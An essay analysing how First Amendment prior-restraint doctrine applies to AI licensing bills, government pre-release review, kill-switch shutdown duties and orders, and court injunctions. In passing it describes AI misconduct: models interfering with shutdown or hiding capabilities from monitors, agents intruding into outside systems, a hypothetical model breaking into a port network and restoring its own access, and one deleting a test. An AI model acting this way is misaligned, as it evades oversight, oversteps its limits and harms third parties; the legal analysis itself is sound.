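In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court considered an ordinance in Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, that required newspapers to get a yearly permit from the mayor for newsracks on public property. The mayor had the discretion to refuse a permit for almost any stated reason and to add any conditions he thought necessary. The Court held, 4–3, that the Plain Dealer could challenge the ordinance on its face without applying for a permit. A newspaper that needs the mayor's approval every year may soften its coverage of the mayor, and nobody can prove afterward that it did so.

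Brennan limited this kind of challenge to licensing laws with "a close enough nexus to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with expression." A newspaper that wants to build an office cannot use *Lakewood* to attack a building permit law, because officials can rarely use such a law to punish the paper for what it prints. Where the nexus exists, the challenge is much easier for a developer to bring. *Moody* normally requires a challenger to address everything a law covers before a court will strike it down, but under *Lakewood* the official's unchecked discretion is itself the defect.

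Later cases relaxed Freedman's safeguards for officials who do not judge what anyone says. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the city licensed adult bookstores, cinemas and other sexually oriented businesses. The police chief had 30 days to act on an application, but the health, fire and building departments had to inspect first, with no deadline. The Court held the licensing scheme invalid as applied to businesses involved in expression. Justice O'Connor's lead opinion, for three justices, required a deadline and prompt judicial review but did not require the city to go to court. She reasoned that the city was not passing judgment on particular films, and that a business owner has more reason to fight for a license than an exhibitor has to fight for a single film. Three other justices would have kept all the safeguards.

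In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), Chicago required a permit for park events of more than 50 people, including both protests and soccer games. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, held that Freedman's safeguards do not apply to a content-neutral permit rule for a public forum. Such a rule needs only adequate standards and effective judicial review. Chicago's rule met both requirements. It listed the grounds for refusal, set a 28-day limit for decisions, and required officials to explain a refusal. One ground was "unreasonable danger" to the health or safety of park users, which the Court found specific enough.

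In *Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), a case about an adult business in Colorado, the Court clarified that prompt judicial review requires a prompt decision as well as a prompt hearing. It added that a state's ordinary court procedures are usually enough if the licensing criteria are objective, such as whether the applicant is an adult and has paid its taxes.

The closest precedent for AI is the *Bernstein* encryption case. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of his program, and federal export rules required a license. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel found source code expressive enough to satisfy *Lakewood*. It held the rules invalid because officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the refusal. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the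 government then loosened its rules, so the decision is not binding. But a developer waiting for government permission to publish model weights could still cite its reasoning.

### Who can stop a release

Prior restraint becomes a problem only when someone outside the company can keep a model from the public. The state laws give no outsider that power. Even the auditor that Illinois requires cannot delay a release, though it can embarrass the developer.

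Federal proposals in the fall of 2026 would give officials a larger role. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted a power to block models. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

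Anthropic circulated its own draft bill that month. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the bill would let a judge in Washington, D.C. halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

| Who decides | Example | Can an official keep the model from the public? |
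|---|---|---|
| The developer tests its model and decides | SB 53; the RAISE Act | No |
| An outside auditor checks the developer | SB 315 | No |
| The government tests but cannot block | The June 2026 executive order, as written | No |
| The government can block | The SAFE AI Act; Anthropic's draft, through a judge | Yes, by acting |
| Release needs approval | The MONITOR Act; the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, by doing nothing |

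The difference between the last two rows matters because a government that must act to block a model has to issue something the developer can challenge in court. If release needs approval instead, a slow or hostile official can block the model by not acting on the application.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, 2026, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None of them would override stronger state laws.

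The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The draft would also regulate development by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other provisions after 18 months.

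In the outline that preceded the draft, the sponsors promised "strong government oversight and due process," according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Unlike the other two bills, the outline is bipartisan. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, so its procedures could change.

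The MONITOR Act would go further on release by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. It would go less far on testing, because independent verification organizations would evaluate the models instead of government testers. Schiff's announcement, as carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "commonsense regulations" for the most dangerous AI development.

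The older Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would also keep models off the market until the government had tested them. But the stated purpose of its testing program is to give Congress data and lessons for future oversight. That purpose is a weak basis for a ban, since the government can collect the data without blocking the model.

### The MONITOR Act under the licensing cases

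A developer challenging the MONITOR Act would first need to show the nexus to expression that *Lakewood* requires. It would argue that the Act singles out one kind of product, which the public uses largely to read and write, and so resembles a rule about newsracks more than one about buildings. The government would reply that it licenses models based on what they can do, and that many of them write software or operate machines without addressing anyone.

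The developer could also argue that the danger of censorship is real. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Trump administration had recently prioritized keeping so-called "woke" AI out of federal agencies. That priority concerned government purchasing rather than public use, but an administration that objects to some models' politics could be tempted to use an approval power to keep those models from the public. A court would probably find a close enough nexus for a public chatbot. It should not find one for a model that a company uses only for its own engineering, or for the SAFE AI Act's limits on automated research.

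Legislators can do more to limit the official's discretion through drafting than they can to weaken the nexus. An instruction to approve models that are "safe" or "in the public interest" would leave the regulator free to refuse almost anything. A better law would name the dangerous capabilities, require the department to publish its tests and passing levels in advance, and require approval of any model that passes. It would also forbid officials to consider the opinions in a model's output and require them to give written reasons for a refusal.

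The government would cite *Thomas* to show that "unreasonable danger" is precise enough. *Thomas* helps the government, but park officials know a lot about crowds, while nobody has much experience deciding which frontier models are too dangerous to release. *Thomas* also concerned the government's management of its own parks, where two groups cannot use the same lawn at once, whereas one company's release of a model does not prevent another company from releasing its own.

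Precise standards can leave out serious dangers. If the law lists only hacking and biological weapons, and a test reveals some other way of killing thousands of people, the regulator might have to approve the model. Congress could address this with a narrow emergency power that expires quickly, rather than by letting the regulator refuse any ordinary application on any ground.

The MONITOR Act may be most open to challenge on timing. Hashim and colleagues describe its approval requirement but not its timetable, and *FW/PBS* shows why a deadline for the department alone would be inadequate. Dallas gave its police chief 30 days but set no deadline for the inspectors. The MONITOR Act's independent verifiers are in the same position as those inspectors. A deadline therefore has to cover the whole process, including the verifier's tests, and the regulator must not be able to restart it by asking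 another question.

The length of the deadline is harder to set. Chicago's 28 days suits an application for a rally, but serious testing of a frontier model could take longer, and *Freedman* requires a brief period without specifying a number of days. The law would be easier to defend if Congress let the review start while the developer was still running its own tests. Congress could then set a deadline of perhaps 30 or 45 days after the developer hands over a finished model.

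The law must also say what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Automatic approval protects speech best, but it could allow the release of a dangerous model because a testing laboratory was short of staff. Automatic refusal would defeat the purpose of the deadline. A sensible compromise would let the regulator keep the model off the market only if it went to court before the deadline.

*Freedman* allows the law to preserve the status quo during the review, which for a new model means keeping it from the public. When a model already on sale is updated, the status quo is that people are using the existing version. The Act should let that version stay available while the regulator examines the new one, unless a separate order bars the existing version.

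Licensing laws normally make the applicant prove that it qualifies. Whether a pre-release testing law can do the same depends on what the reviewers do. A reviewer who checks whether a model can break into a practice network isn't judging anybody's speech, so *Thomas* or *FW/PBS* should permit the usual rule. But if a reviewer reads a model's answers about pathogens and refuses the license because they are too informative, that is much closer to what Maryland's board did. A court could then require the government to start the lawsuit and bear the burden of proof.

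The government can sometimes meet the burden of justifying a prior restraint. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal trial judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. This was only a trial judge's ruling, but it suggests that judges may be willing to block publication in advance when they see evidence of mass-casualty danger.

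Anthropic's draft comes closer to this model, since a judge would decide. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A rule that makes the government prove an imminent catastrophe before it can block anything is easy to defend under *Freedman*. However, the developer holds much of the evidence, and testers may have strong grounds for concern well before they could prove that a disaster is imminent. Congress could keep *Freedman*'s procedure and choose a lower threshold, such as a substantial risk that the developer's safeguards do not control.

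Finally, a developer needs a court that can decide in time. Under *Littleton*, ordinary federal review might be enough if the approval criteria were objective. The vaguer the criteria, the more the law would need to set fixed deadlines for the judge as well as the regulator. A developer also cannot contest a classified test result it is not allowed to see, though the law could let lawyers with security clearances examine the evidence. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court relied only on the public record, even though the government had also filed classified material. But a regulator that uses secret tests may have no public record that explains its decision.

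The SAFE AI Act would do better on some of these points if it requires the Secretary to issue an order to block a model. That advantage would disappear if a developer had to wait for the government's embedded evaluators to finish before deploying a model, since the evaluators could then block it by working slowly. If either bill became law and a court rejected the power to hold back a model, the duty to submit the model for testing could still survive.

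### What the White House asks for

The federal government already reviews some models before release without any of these statutes. The White House's order of June 2, 2026 directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to maintain classified tests of how well models can hack. The agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models." A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies, offer up to 30 days of early access, and help choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

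All of this is voluntary on paper, although The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft would have made the testing mandatory. The signed order disclaims mandatory licensing, but it states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. So a developer that felt forced to take part could not sue simply because officials had ignored the order. It would need a claim under the Constitution or a statute.

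Lawyers doubted from the start that the program would stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" and pointed to its mechanisms, including secret benchmarks and a government-managed review window. Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates." In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the framework was nearly final, but that the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the framework was truly voluntary remained unclear.

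The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic and the government-approved customer list for GPT-5.6 had already given developers reason to wonder. In August, five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). By October 13, Conner (2026) was calling the system "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. The government had still not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

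The demands have since grown. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. They also say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement in effect formalizes what the administration already does.

If that description is right, the existing practice is harder to defend than a well-drafted statute. Under *Lakewood*, a licensing law needs standards that limit the official's discretion, and a developer cannot tell whether a secret framework contains any. The government answers that the licensing cases do not apply because no developer needs a license. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how much pressure officials apply.

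### When a request becomes coercion

Rhode Island gave a similar answer in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A state commission sent book distributors lists of publications that it considered unfit for young people. The commission could not ban anything, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it recommended prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned unsold copies. The Supreme Court observed that people "do not lightly disregard" thinly veiled threats from public officers, and it treated the scheme as a system of prior restraint.

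The Court also thought informality made the system worse. A distributor got no hearing before a title went on the list, and no judge reviewed the commission's choice. The same objection applies to a government review with unpublished standards.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied *Bantam Books* to a modern regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who headed New York's Department of Financial Services, had told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may try to persuade companies to share their views, but they may not threaten a company to punish or suppress speech, even through an intermediary. New York's new AI office is part of the same department that Vullo headed.

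To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the whole context, including an official's tone and power over the company, any mention of consequences, and whether the company took the message as a threat. OpenAI could point out that the Commerce Department had just used its power over exports against a competitor, and that OpenAI objected publicly to the process even as it complied. But an objection does not prove a threat. A company may go along with a request it dislikes because it wants good relations with the government or shares some of the government's concerns. A warning that refusal would lead to a lost contract or an export order would be far stronger evidence.

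The government could also argue that it wanted to prevent hacking, not to silence anyone. In both precedents, officials objected to what somebody was saying. If a court saw a request to delay a model as a request about dangerous conduct, *Vullo* might not apply even if the pressure was heavy. The request for outside auditors is even easier to defend, since hiring an auditor doesn't keep a model from the public. The developer would have a much stronger case if officials asked it to change a model's political answers in exchange for a quick review.

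A developer that depends on official goodwill may prefer not to sue, but others sometimes can. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued even though the notices had gone to their distributor. A customer who lost access to a model would still have to show that the government caused the loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court held that social media users lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. A developer may also have its own reasons for delaying a model.

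### Drug approval or film censorship

Supporters of approval compare it to the rules for drugs and aircraft. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration finds it safe and effective, and an airliner needs a federal certificate before it carries passengers. These agencies are not expected to satisfy *Freedman*. They require proof in advance because the harm can be fatal and the manufacturer knows far more about its product than the public does. Aviation regulators also let people outside the government do some of the checking, as the MONITOR Act would. On this view, a model that can break into a hospital's computers should be inspected even if it also produces speech, such as poems.

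Opponents answer that the Supreme Court once made this mistake about movies. In *Mutual Film v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), it upheld state film censorship because showing movies was "a business, pure and simple." Censors could cut or ban films under that precedent until the Court recognized film as protected speech in *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952). Opponents see chatbots as the next new medium and think that a regulator who controls their release will eventually care about the content of their output.

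Model testing differs from both drug approval and film censorship. Unlike a model, a drug contains no sentences, and its regulator has no political stake in how it works. Maryland's censors watched a finished film and decided whether the public should see it, but a model being tested has not yet written most of what it will produce, and a tester looking for hacking ability has no message to disapprove of.

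The drug comparison is therefore most convincing when approval depends on what a model can do to computers or to its developer's controls. It is weaker when reviewers grade answers that people would read, and weaker still when they examine how the developer shaped the model. They might do so under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, whose criteria would cover the training data, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A reviewer who may refuse a model because of the books its developer chose to train it on has a power similar to that of Maryland's censors.

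## Shutdown capability and shutdown orders

A government that lets a model onto the market without approval may still want to stop it later. It could impose a standing duty on developers to keep a shutdown capability, meaning a technical way to stop the models they control. It could also issue a shutdown order, which tells a developer to stop or restrict a particular model. The duty is like a city requiring a bookstore to install a gas shutoff valve, which affects no books, while the order is like a fire marshal closing the store, which stops every sale. If a court found that the standing duty burdened speech at all, it would probably apply O'Brien. A shutdown order may also be a prior restraint.

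### SB 1047's full-shutdown clause

Before training a covered model, a developer under SB 1047 would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), a law firm's summary of the final bill, explains that this meant stopping all operation of the model, including further training, and of any derivatives in the developer's control. Derivatives included unmodified copies as well as modified ones. When deciding whether to shut a model down, the developer would have had to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power company that relied on the model. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would also have had to be able to cut off a customer's training run.

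Limiting the shutdown duty to models the developer controls matters most for open-weight models. Once a university downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer cannot stop that copy, and SB 1047 would not have required it to. In June 2024, California legislative staff assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch."

The clause did not let an official order a shutdown. Under the June 2024 version, the Attorney General could ask a court to order one, or even the deletion of the model's weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill also let the Attorney General seek injunctions, so a judge would still have decided.

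### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, combines a standing duty with a power to issue orders. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Rep. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

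Under the U.S. House text, the Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder controls, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving users to an earlier version.

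The power to issue orders depends on a "covered incident," which must happen outside structured testing. One kind is a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction. Another is a model hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Unintended conduct by a model also counts if it kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The last kind is a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

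If the Secretary decided, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Where practicable, it would also have to tell users about the order and how it might affect them. The department would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and report to Congress.

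A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

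The bill does not fit the two events its sponsors used to promote it. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the Hugging Face intrusion and the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic, which it describes as an awkward use of an export law. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the intrusion began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors complained that Anthropic's models were too good at hacking, but a capability alone is not an incident. A court asking how the power to issue shutdown orders would reduce the danger might notice that this power largely does not cover Congress's main examples.

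### The standing duty under O'Brien

A duty to maintain a shutdown capability does not stop a model from answering anyone unless the developer uses that capability. The developer has to pay engineers to build and test it, but many developers already have one. Anthropic turned two models off for everyone in June, and OpenAI deactivated its research prototype after the Hugging Face intrusion. A court could reasonably find that the duty does not burden speech and apply only rational-basis review.

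If the court did apply O'Brien, the government should win. The 2026 intrusions show why somebody must be able to stop a model quickly. That interest is unrelated to expression because the same switch stops the model whether it is writing a poem or carrying out a cyberattack. The duty serves the interest better than no duty would, since a company in a hurry might otherwise build a product it could not turn off without disabling its customers' systems. Gibson Dunn expected the technical duties in SB 1047 to survive constitutional challenge and saw the First Amendment risk in the bill's written assessments.

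A challenger might say that a developer will avoid offending officials if it knows they can have its model turned off. Rock Against Racism made a similar argument in *Ward*, saying the city's sound rule was a prior restraint because the technician could cut a performer's volume to nothing. Justice Kennedy rejected this in a footnote. He wrote that government always has the raw power to suppress speech by force, and that the test is whether a rule authorizes officials to suppress speech before it occurs. New York's rule did not, and the city had adopted it partly to avoid having to "pull the plug" on concerts.

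The standing duty is easier to defend than New York's rule because the developer's own staff control the switch. But Kennedy's reasoning does not help defend the Kill Switch Act's separate order power, which authorizes an official to stop a model before it produces its next answer.

The requirement to be able to suspend accounts covers users whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the model's terms of service, and companies' terms can forbid lawful speech, such as erotic fiction or political campaigning. After an incident, the Secretary could order such a suspension, but the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The bill lets only the company seek review, so a suspended user would need another basis for a lawsuit. Congress could avoid most of this problem by deleting the reference to terms of service.

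### Whether the duty discourages open-weight release

A developer cannot recall downloaded copies of a model. If a shutdown duty applied to those copies, the developer could comply only by never publishing weights. The duty would then ban open-weight release of every covered model, even harmless ones, and would probably burden substantially more speech than necessary.

SB 1047 avoided this by limiting shutdown to models the developer controls. The AI Kill Switch Act is less clear. It applies to companies that offer a model through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism, so it probably would not cover a company that only posted weights for download. But a company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights, as some do, would have to be able to shut down "such technology," and the bill does not expressly exclude copies that other people run. A cautious lawyer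 might advise such a company to stop publishing weights until the Secretary issued the rules.

Those rules could change from year to year. When updating the definitions of who and what the bill covers, the Secretary must consider how companies make model weights available, but the bill does not specify whether open release should count for or against coverage. Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by copying SB 1047's language on control.

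This leaves out the copies that are hardest to stop, and the government could object on that ground. But requiring a capability that cannot exist does not make those copies safer. If Congress thinks a particular model is too dangerous to publish, it should openly restrict the model's release and defend that restriction with evidence about the model.

Open weights also make a shutdown order less useful. Turning off the developer's hosted copy would inconvenience ordinary users, while anyone determined to misuse the model could download it or rent it from another company. Such an order might fail even the first half of the *Ward* test.

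### Near and Alexander

In 1927 Jay Near helped publish the *Saturday Press*, an antisemitic Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of letting a gangster run the city's gambling and bootlegging. A Minnesota statute treated any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge permanently barred Near from publishing one. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4 in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called the scheme "the essence of censorship" because Near could publish again only by satisfying a judge that the new paper was acceptable. Even if earlier issues were libelous, the officials' remedy was to sue over them. Hughes allowed exceptions, such as a wartime ban on publishing the sailing dates of troop ships.

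*Alexander v. United States* (1993) reached the opposite result. Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen adult stores and theaters in Minnesota. A jury convicted him of obscenity and racketeering crimes involving seven obscene magazines and videotapes. The trial court ordered him to forfeit his businesses and almost $9 million, and the government destroyed his stock, including material the jury had not found obscene. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that the forfeiture was punishment for past crimes and that Alexander could open another adult bookstore the next day with untainted money. He contrasted it with injunctions that forbid future speech, which he called classic prior restraints. Kennedy dissented because he thought destroying a whole speech business over a few illegal items threatened free expression in much the same way as censorship.

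A shutdown order forbids a model from operating in the future, as the injunction forbade Near's newspaper. But the developer may release a different model the next day, just as Alexander could open a new business after the forfeiture. *Alexander* still gives the government only limited support, because a jury had convicted Alexander of crimes, while the Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary only to consult two other officials before ordering a shutdown.

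### Unsafe premises or a banned newspaper

The government would compare a shutdown to closing an unsafe building. *Arcara* allowed the closure of a bookstore used for prostitution, even though this also stopped it from selling lawful books. Officials may close other dangerous businesses before any hearing. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) upheld a statute that let federal inspectors immediately stop mining that endangered the public, partly because the operator could get a prompt review. A model that is breaking into hospital computer systems seems to pose at least as urgent a danger as an unstable mine.

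The developer would answer that mines do not produce speech and that the customers of a closed bookstore can buy the same books elsewhere. There may be no other source for the stopped model's answers. If a model that answers 100 million questions a day commits one intrusion, a total shutdown to prevent another would also stop all of those answers, most of them lawful, every day. The developer would also argue that its model's earlier misconduct does not justify a ban on its future answers, just as Near's earlier articles did not justify a ban on his future ones.

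The company would also object to the Secretary's discretion. A large model will almost certainly pursue some goal that its developer did not intend, even if it only deletes a test it was supposed to fix. The Secretary might therefore find a "loss-of-control scenario" at nearly any company and act only against the one whose chatbot criticizes the president. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over a deleted test, but the company would have to obey the order before a judge could enforce that requirement. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier 2026) similarly warns that kill-switch proposals are dangerously unclear about who may stop a model, what stops, and when.

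The government has the better argument when a model has done something dangerous and could do it again. A court would probably treat a shutdown order issued after an intrusion as content-neutral, because the order would not be based on the views expressed in the model's output. In Near v. Minnesota, by contrast, the state stopped a newspaper because of what it had printed. The loss of lawful output would still matter, but mainly in deciding how much of the model the government may shut down and for how long.

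### An order after a model attacks outside systems

Suppose a shipping company asks a hosted model to find cheaper routes. The model breaks into a port's network to get port schedules and disables a crane system in the process. Nobody told it to do this, and it was not in a test. The Secretary orders the developer to shut the model down for everyone.

The port would have suffered the same harm if nobody had read the model's output, so the order should count as unrelated to suppressing expression. It is probably also narrowly tailored for the first day or two, because investigators do not yet know how the model got in, whether other copies are doing the same thing, or whether it has left anything behind.

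A week later, they may know that the model can attack a network only when it has tools for running commands. The developer could remove those tools and let people keep using the model to write letters and study chemistry. Continuing the total shutdown would then restrict a great deal of speech unrelated to ports. The Secretary would need a reason why removing the tools was not enough, such as evidence that the model had previously restored its own access.

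### An order because of what a model tells users

Suppose a developer updates a chatbot that it meant to keep politically neutral, and the chatbot starts urging people not to pay federal taxes. The chatbot has not broken into anything, but the Secretary reasons that it is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, calls this a loss of control, and orders a shutdown.

The order resembles the one in *Near* because the government is stopping a source of speech over what it said. Urging the public to resist taxes is usually protected when a person does it, and under *Lamont* the chatbot's readers would have a First Amendment interest even if the chatbot has none. The government could reply that nobody is being censored because nobody chose this message, which is a decent answer to the developer but a poor one to readers. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny and presume the order invalid.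 Congress should narrow the definition of an incident to exclude changes in a model's opinions.

The case is harder if some of the output is harmful and perhaps unprotected. Florida alleges that ChatGPT gave users dangerous medical advice, helped people plan killings, and offered instructions to children considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A state can seek penalties for past violations of a valid law without restraining future speech. A court might also order a company to stop giving a specific kind of answer after finding it unlawful, but it could not easily shut down the whole chatbot. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), the Supreme Court held that Texas could not use its nuisance law to stop a cinema from showing future films that no court had yet found obscene just because it had shown obscene ones in the past.

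### Slowing a model or stopping it

Throttling, or slowing a model down, resembles turning down the volume at the bandshell. At a tenth of normal speed, an answer that usually takes five seconds takes 50, which is annoying, but the user still gets the same information. An attack that tries 100,000 passwords an hour drops to 10,000, which gives defenders more time. But throttling will not stop an attack that needs only one well-chosen command, and slowing a model to one answer a day effectively shuts it down.

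Disabling a dangerous capability will often fit the problem better than throttling or a total shutdown. It leaves ordinary conversation at full speed and can stop the attack completely if investigators know which capability to disable. The Kill Switch Act sensibly makes the Secretary consider throttling and disabling capabilities when writing the rules, but it does not require the Secretary to try them before ordering a total shutdown. A total shutdown is easiest to justify when a model is resisting control or nobody understands the attack.

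### Temporary and indefinite orders

A temporary order is easier to defend because officials can justify it by what they do not yet know. The longer the order lasts, the more a court should expect them to have learned. The FRONTIER Act, the other federal bill with emergency orders, handles this much better than the Kill Switch Act.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
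| Who issues the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Required finding | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order |
| Duration | No end date | 45 days if provisional; 90 days if final, renewable with a new finding |
| First review | The company petitions within 48 hours, and silence for five days means refusal | Expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order |
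| Highest penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

The missing end date could cause problems even if the original order was justified. If the developer fixed the defect on day 70, the 48-hour deadline to seek reconsideration and the 60-day deadline to go to court under the bill would both have passed. The Secretary could lift the order voluntarily, but the bill gives the developer no procedure for demanding it. An order that was a reasonable emergency measure in the first week would have become an indefinite ban.

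Congress could fix this by making each order expire after a few weeks unless the government persuades a judge to extend it. *Freedman*'s safeguards would support the same approach if a court applied them. The government could still act immediately in an emergency, and the developer would get a prompt decision from someone outside the department that stopped its model.

### Court orders under Madsen

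A judge may also stop a model without a kill-switch statute, by issuing an injunction against a company that has broken another law. The standard for injunctions that burden speech comes from *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994). A Florida judge had ordered anti-abortion protesters not to block a clinic. When they kept impeding access, the judge issued a broader order that imposed a 36-foot buffer zone and several other restrictions.

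Rehnquist, again writing for the Court, held that a content-neutral injunction must "burden no more speech than necessary" to serve a significant government interest. This test is stricter than the one in *Ward*, which forbids only a burden substantially greater than necessary. He explained that injunctions carry a greater risk of censorship and discrimination than statutes because they apply to particular people rather than to everyone. Justice Antonin Scalia wanted strict scrutiny. Justice John Paul Stevens wanted a more lenient test than the one for statutes, because the people under an injunction have already broken the law.

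The Court upheld the injunction's buffer zone around the clinic's entrances and driveway, partly because the first, narrower order had failed, and it upheld the noise limits. It struck down the ban on approaching patients uninvited within 300 feet of the clinic. That ban covered peaceful conversations as well as threats. Rehnquist also denied that the injunction was a prior restraint like the one in *Near*, because the protesters could still express their message elsewhere and the judge had acted because of their unlawful conduct, not their message.

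This reasoning helps a government that wants to stop a model after an intrusion. It also suggests that a court reviewing a Homeland Security order might apply *Madsen* instead of *Ward*, since the order would target one company and no judge would have found a violation first.

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance among the claims. Public nuisance was also Minnesota's theory in *Near*, so that label will not protect an order aimed at what ChatGPT says. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

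On September 28 the state asked for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. It would also bar minors in Florida from using the chatbot and restrict its use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations. The motion cites the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

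Under *Madsen*, a judge should consider these requests separately. The ban on misrepresentation is the easiest to grant, because the First Amendment does not protect deceptive advertising. The limit on first-person language is much harder to defend, because it would control how a chatbot words otherwise lawful answers. The ban on minors would keep teenagers from getting homework help from ChatGPT as well as dangerous answers.

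The request about new models is the most closely tied to conduct, because of the intrusions, but it is very broad. A state trial judge in Florida would decide whether people in every state could use OpenAI's next model. The state would have to show why a narrower order, such as one requiring OpenAI to isolate its hacking tests from the internet, would not work. It would also have to define the guardrails. If an outsider had to approve them first, the order would begin to resemble a licensing requirement.

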